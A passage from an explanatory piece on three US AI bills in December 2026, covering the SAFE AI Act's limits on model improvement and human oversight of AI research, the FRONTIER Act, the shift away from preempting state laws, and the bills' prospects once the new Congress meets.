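The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people told pollsters they wanted, which was slower AI development rather than none. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated research. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and in the 18 months before December 2026 AI improved faster than almost all forecasters had expected. The FRONTIER Act would fail the first test in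 the campaigners' letter because the government wouldn't set binding standards.

The treatment of state laws shows how far Congress had moved. The moratorium the House passed in May 2025 would have lasted ten years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an early version of the FRONTIER Act, proposed in June 2026 by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

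The same change may have reduced Republican support for the bills. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version by early December, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make it easier to hold a vote. They would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto by Trump.
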